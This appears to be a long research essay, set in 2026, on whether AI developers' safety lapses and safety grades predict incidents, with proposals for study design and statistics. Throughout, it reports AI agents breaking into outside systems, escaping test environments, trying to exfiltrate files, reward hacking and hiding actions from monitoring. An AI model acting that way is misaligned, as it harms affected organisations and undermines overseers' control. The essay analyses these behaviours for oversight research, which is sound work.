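One likely explanation is that the tests that expose a company to incidents also earn it a better grade. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August all happened during tests of hacking ability. For assessing risks, which includes testing for dangerous abilities, the reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four companies failed.

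If every developer's agents escaped from one hacking test in 100, a developer that ran 400 tests a year would average four escapes a year. One that ran 20 would have an 82 per cent chance of having none, although its agents would be just as hard to contain.

Even very rare behaviour can occur many times when a model is heavily used. In October 2026 Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, which blocked the attempt. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that other researchers thought behaviour left over from training was a more likely cause than spying. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week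 could have up to 100 attempts in that time.

More capable models may also be better at escaping the limits set for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven of them through hacking tests and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits it had set. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. Because the Institute ran the tests itself, differences in what companies disclose can't explain the result. It had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

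If capability explains the lapses, a company that builds the most capable agents would still be more likely to cause a serious accident, even if its managers were as careful as anyone else's. But that forecast would be based on what the company builds, and its record of small lapses would add little.

Disclosure probably matters as well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai received the five best grades, and they were also the only companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Answering it was one of the 37 indicators, and a company that describes its practices gives reviewers more to reward. A more open company is thus likely to have both a better grade and more incidents on the public record.

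Chinese developers publish very little about safety tests. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) relays findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 857 model releases by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those 31 had them by the time of release. It warns that a missing result doesn't prove that a company ran no test. Chinese companies may publish less partly because they answer to regulators under binding rules, and so have less need to publish voluntary promises.

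When a company discloses little, outsiders have to find its incidents. A competitor reported Qwen's attempted upload. According to the Straits Times, an American security firm revealed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had escaped from a British government testing environment. Moonshot isn't among the nine graded companies, but its case makes it less likely that only the best-graded developers have models that escape.

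If California's figures are right, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of its losses of control. If another developer had three such incidents, each with a one-in-three chance of becoming public, there would be a 30 per cent chance that nobody outside the company had heard of any of them.

Some critics suspect that companies have a commercial reason to disclose break-ins. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London quoted by Xinhua, said that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking skill "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Developers with weaker models would have less to gain from such publicity. Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, has its own reasons to favour this account. The theory also fits poorly with the incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose.

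The remaining possibility is that something about how the best-graded companies work makes their models more likely to break out. For example, they may train models that are more inclined to cheat. The Hugging Face investigators thought that the agent was looking for the answers to its test instead of solving the problem, a form of reward hacking.

Tests run on several developers' models don't support this version. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of leading models, summarised in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and two Anthropic models in 4.1 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. If a tendency to cheat explained the incidents, we would expect xAI to have had some and Anthropic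 few.

The comparison is far from decisive. OpenAI and Anthropic had several months after the summer's incidents to change how they trained their models. The attack on Hugging Face mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards, which Gray Swan could not have included in a test of released products. Models from the same company can also differ greatly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

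A real link is more plausible among the leading developers. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, while Anthropic's first disclosure involved three. Both companies run highly capable agents and test them heavily, so exposure may explain less of this gap than of the gap between OpenAI and Mistral. Weaker monitoring at OpenAI would be consistent with the warnings that two of its employees reportedly gave before the attack. But OpenAI may have run more agents or searched its records more thoroughly, and neither company has published the figures needed to compare them.

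People have also searched OpenAI's past more thoroughly than anyone else's. In November 2026 Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relayed a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the company, who said that security concerns had reached its executives and board over several years. Among the concerns were that too many employees could read internal documents and that researchers often changed testing tools without rigorously checking the security of each change. These accounts appeared after the summer's incidents and the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device. Insiders at xAI or Mistral might describe similar problems if five of them spoke to Reuters.

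According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI made a similar argument in response to the lawsuit, saying that all large AI developers face these risks and that California had singled out one company for an industry-wide problem. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this defence, but refuting it would require evidence about other developers.

Exposure and disclosure seem enough to explain most of the relationship between grades and incidents. Both would produce it even if all nine companies were equally careful. The companies could still differ greatly in care without a record like this one showing it.

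### What outsiders have been able to check

Much of this record depends on the companies' own accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues notes that there is little outside checking of whether developers follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were true. A company may therefore score low because it discloses little, or high because it states good intentions.

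METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

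OpenAI has since agreed to give four research groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will look for signs that models are sabotaging their developers' work, but it can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance. OpenAI can also withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Until auditors have done some work, nobody outside the companies can say how many agent-hours each developer ran or how many lapses each one recorded. The count of incidents for 2026 is also provisional. Anthropic's earliest known break-in took more than three months to become public, so some incidents from the last months of the year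 will probably become public only in 2027.

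## How a fair comparison set of AI developers could be built

Anyone who starts a study of AI developers in late 2026 already knows whose agents broke into other organisations' systems and which companies weakened their pledges. That knowledge could affect every choice the researcher makes, from which companies to include to what counts as a lapse. The researcher can guard against this by writing down the rules for these choices before counting anything.

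| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose developers by a rule that ignores how they turned out | Selecting on the outcome |
| Keep developers that have left the frontier | Studying only survivors |
| Fix the unit of comparison and measure exposure | Mistaking activity for danger |
| Code lapses by kind, without knowing the outcomes | Hindsight |
| Search equally hard at every company | Finding more lapses where people looked harder |
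| Define both kinds of costly failure in advance | Choosing the definition that gives the most striking result |
| List the expensive commitments that companies kept | Counting only the broken ones |
| Have outsiders look for incidents | Rewarding companies that disclose little |

### Choosing the developers

The safest way to choose the companies is to use a list or legal definition that someone else drew up for another purpose. There are three main candidates.

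| List | Size | How a company gets on it | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | Agrees to the commitments | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Sends in a signed form | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No list in either law; probably around ten large developers | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers that train with less computing power |

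The UK government announced that 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 had agreed to publish safety frameworks and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The list predates the break-ins of 2026. It includes companies from several countries, and some, such as Samsung and IBM, that have not competed to build the most capable models.

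By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, so eight signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), had not published the framework they promised. A study limited to companies with published frameworks would exclude these eight because of one of the lapses under study.

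*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign it, and many signatories make small or specialised models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

Companies may also have signed the EU code of practice for opposite reasons. A careful developer gives up little by signing. However, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which would also attract a developer that expects to get into trouble.

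The code's signatories change over time. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025, while the European Commission's September 2026 list had 21 full signatories. One company, Accexible, was on the list in April 2026 but not in September. The Commission's *General FAQ* also states that there is no deadline for signing. Researchers would therefore have to save a dated copy of the list, or companies could enter or leave the study because of something that happened during it.

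The American state laws use computing power to define which developers they cover. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives the same thresholds for New York, where the law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

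Computing power is a less subjective test than willingness to sign, but it can miss capable developers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses to process that token). DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is only 3 per cent of the threshold, although V3 competed with leading American models.

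Few developers publish their computing power, so outsiders also have to estimate who qualifies. Large developers must register in New York by 1 January 2027, which may settle some cases. But the definitions could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update that state's definitions, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices the state still faces. If lawmakers widened a definition after an accident to cover the company involved, a researcher who used the new definition would be selecting on the outcome.

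A reasonable compromise is to take the 20 Seoul signatories and add every other developer that had a model in the top ten of a named public leaderboard on 7 February 2025. The UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on that date. The rule would almost certainly add DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model the month before, and perhaps Alibaba. A researcher choosing the date in 2026 could still pick one that gives a convenient answer, so the analysis is worth repeating with the EU list and the legal definition.

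### Keeping the developers that fell behind

The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its index partly because they were still among the leading developers in 2026. A developer that delayed releases to finish its tests could have dropped out of such a sample. Carelessness could then look harmless, as with Denrell's surviving corner-cutters.

Inflection AI shows how quickly a company can leave the field. Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed the Seoul commitments. Researchers should follow such a company until it stops training advanced models, then record the date and the reason. Deleting it from the data would lose its earlier lapses, while counting it as safe for years afterwards would credit it with avoiding accidents it had no opportunity to have.

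Staff who move take their habits with them, but the old company's lapses should not automatically count against their new employer. The researcher needs a rule for mergers and mass hirings, and the simplest is to assign each lapse to the company that controlled the model at the time and note where the people responsible went.

### What to compare, and for how long

A study could use one row of data per developer, per model release, or per developer per quarter. One row per developer hides the order of events. One row per release works well for recording missing documents, but leaves no row for the attack on Hugging Face, which mainly involved an unreleased research model.

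The best unit of analysis is probably the developer-quarter (one developer observed for one quarter), because a researcher can then compare lapses in one quarter with failures in later ones. Following 22 developers for two years would produce 176 rows, but rows from the same developer are too similar to count as independent evidence.

Comparing lapses in one quarter with failures in the next does not fully distinguish remote lapses from the early stages of an accident. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert in June and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the alert would count as a lapse in the previous quarter. Coders should leave out any lapse that involves the same test and system as the failure.

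For accidents, the best measure of exposure would be the number of hours capable agents run with access to tools or the internet. Until auditors collect these figures, researchers would have to use rough substitutes, such as the number of hacking tests or major releases.

### Coding the lapses

The trucking studies found that some violations were much more informative than others, so coders should record each kind of lapse separately. They should also count how many opportunities a company had to commit each kind.

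| Kind of lapse | When it counts | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing document | A promised or legally required document is not public when due | Documents due |
| Evaluation not run | The company skips a test that its own policy or the law requires | Tests due |
| Weakened pledge | A new policy demands less than the old one in the same situation | Pledges in force |
| Failed safeguard | A protection the company says it uses does not work | Hours of use, or outside attempts to defeat it |

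Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is a starting point. Two scorers independently judged 480 company-indicator pairs and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. Companies passed about 53 per cent of the items, and two people giving out passes at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers therefore closed only about half the gap between chance and full agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, which careful coding cannot entirely fix.

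Wang and colleagues refined their criteria as they scored, which is sensible in a first attempt. In a study of whether lapses predict failures, doing so would let coders adjust the criteria to fit companies they already had opinions about. The coders could instead practise on companies outside the study, then finalise the criteria before scoring the companies in it.

They would also need a code for "not applicable", so that a company doesn't look more careful just because a rule doesn't apply to its products. In the White House study, 14 companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

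Coders may read a document more harshly if they know that the company later had a break-in. For past quarters, one team could collect the documents and remove the names of companies and models before another team codes them. Many releases will still be recognisable, and asking the coders to guess the company behind each document would show how often this happens. For future quarters, a simpler solution is to code each one soon after it ends, before any later accident can influence the coders, and publish the codes.

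The Future of Life Institute's grades would not work as a substitute for this coding. In July 2026 the Institute added an indicator on major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, so the grades now include part of what the researcher is trying to predict.

Equal search effort means checking the same places for every company, in both Chinese and English, and spending the same amount of time on each document that was due. Wang and colleagues supplemented their reading with an identical automated search for each company and indicator, and accepted only what companies had published themselves. This restriction stops famous companies from accumulating more lapses because journalists write about them more. But companies seldom announce that a safeguard failed, so coders could also accept press reports and regulators' findings, as long as they mark the source and check whether the results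 change without them.

### Grok 4 as a worked entry

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published a card dated 20 August, 42 days later. A coder who checked xAI's website at the end of the quarter would have found the card and recorded nothing, so the search has to use copies of the site saved on the day of release.

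It is less clear which rule xAI had broken. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August. xAI had not signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise public transparency about how they assess risks, but these set no deadline for a model card. A strict coder would record no lapse, while one who read the commitments more broadly would record "late document, 42 days". The entry should include both, so that readers can see whether the study's conclusions depend on such cases.

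xAI's safety framework is a clearer case. In February 2025 the company published a draft and said that it would issue a revised version within three months. The final version also came out on 20 August, more than three months late. Here there was a definite promise with a date.

The missing card does not show that xAI skipped its tests. Dan Hendrycks, one of its safety advisers, said in July that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and the card later reported results. Coding the case as "evaluation not run" would therefore be wrong. A coder working in July, with only Hendrycks's statement as evidence, should have entered "unknown" and updated the entry in August.

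The day before the release, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. Coders should record these in a separate entry from the late model card, as a possible failed safeguard. Otherwise, a coder who remembers the messages might judge the late card more severely than the same delay at another company.

An equally thorough search of other developers would find similar cases. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Coders need rules for both situations, since a company could otherwise avoid having a lapse recorded by calling a product experimental or a model less advanced. If both cases count alongside xAI's, three leading developers had a late or missing document within four months, and the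 lapse does little to distinguish xAI.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has made it illegal for any frontier developer to release a new model before publishing a transparency report for it. The study would have to record which rules applied in each quarter, because otherwise companies would seem to become more careless when the rules became stricter.

xAI has no known break-ins, so for now its late documents count as lapses without a later accident.

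### Defining the failures in advance

The study could sort accidents into several levels of harm. The lowest might be a model entering an outside system without permission. A middle level might be an injury, a death or losses above $10 million. The highest could borrow SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, in which one incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Researchers should report results for every level they named at the start. If they chose one after seeing the data, they could pick the level that made lapses look important or irrelevant.

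Researchers should date an accident by when it happened, not when it became public. Waiting six months before analysing a quarter would catch some accidents that are disclosed late, such as Anthropic's April break-in, but not all.

A study of broken commitments needs a different list. It should include every occasion on which a company reached a threshold that made its promise costly to keep, whether or not it kept the promise. Suppose a company faces 16 such occasions and keeps its promise on 12 of them. If the press reports all four breaches but only two of the kept promises, the company appears to break two-thirds of its promises when it actually breaks a quarter.

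To find promises that developers kept, researchers could check every major release, policy deadline and known request for an exception, whether or not anything newsworthy happened. The table shows how some known cases might look in such a register.

| Occasion | Cost of holding to the commitment | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power to a safety team | Scarce hardware | Broken, if the reported 1 to 2 per cent is right |
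| Anthropic's pledge to pause whatever its competitors did, February 2026 | Future releases | Weakened before it fell due |
| The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use | A contract | Kept |
| Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws | Revenue from a general release | Restricted; kept if its policy required this |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits | A planned October release | Shelved; kept if its policy required this |

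The last two entries are provisional because a company can hold back a product without having promised to. Holding it back is still evidence of caution, but it doesn't show how the company treats promises it would like to escape. Coders should check the policy in force at the time and quote the relevant clause.

Some pledges cannot yet be kept or broken. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. No company has committed to slowing or pausing first. The register should list such a pledge as "not yet tested".

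Companies also help decide whether they have reached a threshold. A developer could avoid an expensive safeguard by choosing an easy test or interpreting a borderline result generously. When outside evaluators disagree with the company's reading, the register should include the occasion as disputed, because leaving it out would reward the company for grading itself leniently.

### What companies must report

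If every developer had to report the same kinds of incidents to the same office, differences in openness would matter much less. American states have begun to build such a system, but its definitions are too narrow for a fair comparison.

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait for an investigation to finish. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a similar Illinois law starts at the same time and also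 requires independent audits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
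- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. A researcher who relied on the state's reports could therefore miss the best-known AI incident of the year.

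Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since called for the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such an amendment would make the law apply much more directly to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

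Even complete reports would not reach researchers in a usable form. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and from 2027 California will publish only yearly summaries without company names. New York will also publish a yearly summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. If a summary listed only a total of 12 incidents across the industry, researchers could not tell whether they happened at the companies with the most lapses.

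A state agency could compare incident reports with a published list of lapses and release only the totals, because SB 53 lets officials pass the reports to other appropriate state agencies. With perhaps ten large developers, though, readers might be able to identify individual companies.

These laws should do more to help researchers find lapses. Large developers in California must follow their own safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days, which makes weakened pledges easier to spot. New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But penalties for breaking promises give companies a reason to promise less, so a fall in recorded breaches could mean better conduct or vaguer frameworks.

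### Checking what the companies missed

Outside auditors can estimate how many incidents a company overlooked or left out. Suppose a company's log for a quarter contains 30 episodes in which an agent exceeded its limits. Auditors search the same records independently and find 20 episodes, of which 12, or 60 per cent, are in the company's log. If the company logged the same share of all episodes, the true total is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50.

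Suppose a second company logged only ten episodes and its auditors also found 20, with four in common. The company had logged 20 per cent of the auditors' cases, so its estimated total is ten divided by 0.2, again 50. Its log is a third as long as the first company's, but it seems to have had as many episodes.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. It works only if the two searches are independent. If the company and its auditors both find the obvious episodes and both miss the well-hidden ones, the estimate will be too low. Auditors should therefore search a random sample of records, without guidance from the company, and do the same at each developer.

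No American law yet guarantees this everywhere. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed the requirement. New York has instead set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review safety frameworks. If the centre ran the same tests on every developer's models, the results would not depend on what each company chooses to publish.

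### Are the developers comparable?

The developers may have too little in common for a simple comparison. Mistral releases model weights for anyone to run, Google has a huge advertising business, and OpenAI runs agents that a smaller company could not afford. Researchers can account for some of these differences by comparing companies with similarly capable models in the same quarter, as the trucking studies matched trucks on the same road at the same time of day.

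Researchers can also compare each developer with itself. If lapses are precursors, a company should have more of them in the quarters leading up to a failure than in its other quarters. Fixed differences between companies, such as where they are based, cannot affect this comparison. But developers change quickly, which weakens it. A company may become both more hurried and more exposed to failure as its models improve. The comparison also cannot show whether one developer is generally safer than another.

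A more serious objection is that careful companies disclose more, which gives coders more lapses to find. This affects late documents least, because anyone can check whether a report was public on its due date. For other kinds of lapse, coders should record "no lapse" and "unknown" separately. Suppose two companies each have ten tests due. One publishes records showing that it missed one, so its lapse rate is 10 per cent. The other shows that it ran four but doesn't disclose whether it ran the other six, so its rate could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A researcher who counted those six tests as run would wrongly conclude that the second company was safer.

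This range reflects the uncertainty but may be too wide to be useful. If the ranking of two companies depends on how the researcher treats the unknowns, the researcher cannot rank them from the data until an auditor has checked those unknowns.

Imitation is harder to deal with. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pause pledges, some of them citing competitors, so their four decisions were not independent. Good practices spread as well. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on safety frameworks, averaged 74 per cent on the White House commitments, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership might have improved their practices, or companies that already had good practices might have been more likely to join.

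If every developer copies the same lapse, comparing developers cannot reveal its effect. Coders can record who acted first and who followed, then compare the two groups during the months in between. They could also check whether accidents became more common across the industry afterwards, but more capable models could also explain any increase.

### Adding companies from other industries

Researchers could enlarge the small sample of AI developers by adding companies in other industries that face similar pressures. But a likelihood ratio taken mostly from hospitals or airlines might not apply to OpenAI, because a late report could be a trivial delay in one industry and a sign of serious trouble in another. Researchers should therefore analyse each industry separately and combine the results only if they are similar.

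Drug companies would be a useful comparison for broken commitments. The US Food and Drug Administration sometimes approves a drug on condition that its maker completes further studies. These can cost the company money, either because they are expensive to run or because they show that the drug does not work. The agency publishes a database of both fulfilled and delayed obligations, so researchers would not have to search the news for kept promises. They could test whether companies that file routine paperwork late are more likely to delay an expensive study.

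Cloud-computing companies may be a closer match to AI developers when comparing accidents, since both run complicated software connected to other people's systems. But cloud companies' failures usually begin with an outside attacker or a faulty update, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. A finding about cloud companies would be most useful for lapses both industries share, such as unmonitored accounts or overly broad access to internal data.

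## How much a handful of developers can show

Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had models that reached outside systems without permission: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) names the same four. For any kind of lapse, a researcher would compare how many of the four had it with how many of the other five did. The sample is small enough to count every possible result.

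### Dividing nine companies by chance

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if the lapse had nothing to do with the outcome. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, Ronald Fisher (1956) imagined a lady who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She would taste eight cups in random order, four made each way. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four.

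Suppose that exactly four of the nine developers have a certain lapse, and that they are the same four that had break-ins. There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine, so if the lapse is unrelated to break-ins, the chance of this match is 1 in 126, or 0.8 per cent. That is well below the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, so even nine companies can produce a significant result.

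The four developers that had break-ins are also the four that weakened their pledges to pause. But four of the other five had no published framework, so they had nothing to weaken. Among the five developers that had a framework, the two groups would match by chance one time in five.

In Fisher's experiment, the random order rules out explanations other than taste and luck. Nobody assigned pledges to AI developers at random, so a low probability of getting the result by chance makes luck unlikely but doesn't rule out any other explanation. The four developers with break-ins also have the four best safety grades, and the same test makes luck an unlikely explanation for that pattern too.

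The result also depends on how we classify two doubtful cases. If we count Alibaba's cryptocurrency-mining agent as a break-in, five companies have had one, and the four companies that weakened their pledges would all be among those five by chance 4 per cent of the time. If we count Alibaba's case but not Google's, only three of the four companies that weakened their pledges had break-ins, and a match at least that good would occur by chance 17 per cent of the time.

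The number of companies with a lapse limits what the test can show. The table gives the chance of the strongest possible pattern, in which the four companies with break-ins include as many of the companies with the lapse as possible.

| Developers with the lapse | Chance of the strongest possible pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 9 (44%) |
| 2 | 6 in 36 (17%) |
| 3 | 4 in 84 (4.8%) |
| 4 | 1 in 126 (0.8%) |
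| 5 | 5 in 126 (4.0%) |
| 6 | 10 in 84 (12%) |
| 7 | 10 in 36 (28%) |
| 8 | 5 in 9 (56%) |
| 9 | Certain |

If eight of the nine developers have the lapse, the strongest possible evidence that it predicts break-ins is that the ninth had none. Five of the nine had no break-in, so this would happen by chance five times in nine. A lapse that nearly every developer shares therefore cannot be tested in this group, however dangerous it may be. Only lapses at three, four or five developers can produce a pattern with a less than 5 per cent probability of arising by chance.

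Even a good warning sign would often fail the test. Suppose that 90 per cent of developers heading for a break-in have a lapse and 30 per cent of the others do, as in the invented industry with an odds ratio of 21. With four companies in the first group and five in the second, the p-value would fall below 5 per cent only about 40 per cent of the time. If the percentages were 39 and 15, as for out-of-service defects on North Carolina's trucks, it would do so about 8 per cent of the time.

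Testing many kinds of lapse creates the opposite problem. The index has 37 indicators. If exactly four companies failed each one, and the indicators were unrelated to break-ins and to each other, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one matched the break-ins perfectly. A researcher who reported only that indicator would again be selecting on the outcome, this time by choosing the indicator that fit it.

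### When nothing has gone wrong

Suppose five developers publish their safety reports late and none has a serious accident in the following year. Five cases are too few to show that late reports are harmless. If each developer independently had a 45 per cent chance of an accident, all five would still avoid one about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At 95 per cent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with an accident probability of up to about 45 per cent. If the true probability were 20 per cent, all five would avoid an accident about a third of the time.

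Doctors face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend estimating the highest risk that cannot be ruled out by dividing three by the number of patients. For a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations, that risk is 3 per cent. This shortcut is for samples of more than 30. For five developers it would give 60 per cent, which is too high.

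None of the nine developers has yet had an escaped agent cause large-scale harm. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 28 per cent for that risk over the period observed, and lowering the limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 developers without such harm. We can't make the same calculation for the five developers without known break-ins, because we selected them for having none. Across the whole group, four of nine developers have had known break-ins, with a 95 per cent range of 14 to 79 per cent.

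A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about drug trials. California's figures suggest that a break-in at OpenAI has a one-in-three chance of becoming public. If each of the five other developers had exactly one break-in, with the same chance of becoming public, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of the five became public.

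### Counting releases instead of companies

A researcher could enlarge the sample by counting model releases instead of developers. If nine developers each made eight major releases, the sample would grow from nine to 72. But one company's releases come from much the same staff working under the same policy, so the eighth release adds less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this overlap by the within-group correlation, the share of all the variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if releases from the same developer are no more alike than releases from different ones, and 1 if they are identical. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for the extra students a study needs when it recruits them in whole classes. Turned round and applied to releases, it becomes:

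equivalent independent releases = releases ÷ (1 + correlation × (releases per developer − 1))

If releases from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the 72 releases provide as much information as 72 ÷ 4.5, or 16, independent ones. Most published correlations of this kind are between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the releases would be equivalent to 30 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI developers, but it could well be higher than for students who share a class. Waiting for more releases would not help much either. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the number to 144 would raise the equivalent number of independent releases only from 16 to 17, and no number of releases from nine developers could raise it above 18.

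Ignoring the overlap can make a researcher far too confident. The four developers that weakened their pledges would account for 32 of the 72 releases. If a researcher treated every release as independent, the calculated chance of the match with the break-ins would fall from 1 in 126 to less than 1 in 100 billion billion, without any new information about the companies.

The formula applies to lapses by the whole company, such as a weakened policy. Other lapses, such as a late model card, vary from release to release. For these, a researcher can compare releases by the same developer, which avoids some of the problem.

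### Comparing a developer with itself

Comparing a developer's quarters before a failure with its earlier quarters works like the case-crossover design in medicine, in which people serve as their own controls. *Core Concepts* describes this design in an overview of such studies.

Suppose each of the four developers skipped safety tests in exactly one of the eight quarters before its first break-in. If skipped tests had nothing to do with break-ins, the chance that all four companies skipped them in the quarter just before the break-in would be 1 in 4,096. With only two quarters of history for each company, it would be 1 in 16. Longer histories therefore make the statistical test much stronger.

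But a trend over the two years could produce the same result. Suppose developers skip tests in 10 per cent of quarters at the start and 60 per cent at the end because they have many more tests to run. If their models meanwhile become capable of breaking out, skipped tests will look six times as common before break-ins as they were at the start, even if they did not contribute to them. Researchers don't always correct for such trends. *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* found three studies that did not adjust for a trend their own papers had reported. Here, the correction would require data from developers without break-ins, and there are only five.

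According to *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency*, the method also assumes that the cause acts briefly and has no effects that carry over into later periods. It could therefore reveal the danger of a rushed quarter, but not of a permanently weak safety culture. A company that was always careless would have lapses in every quarter, and the comparison would remove its carelessness along with its other fixed characteristics.

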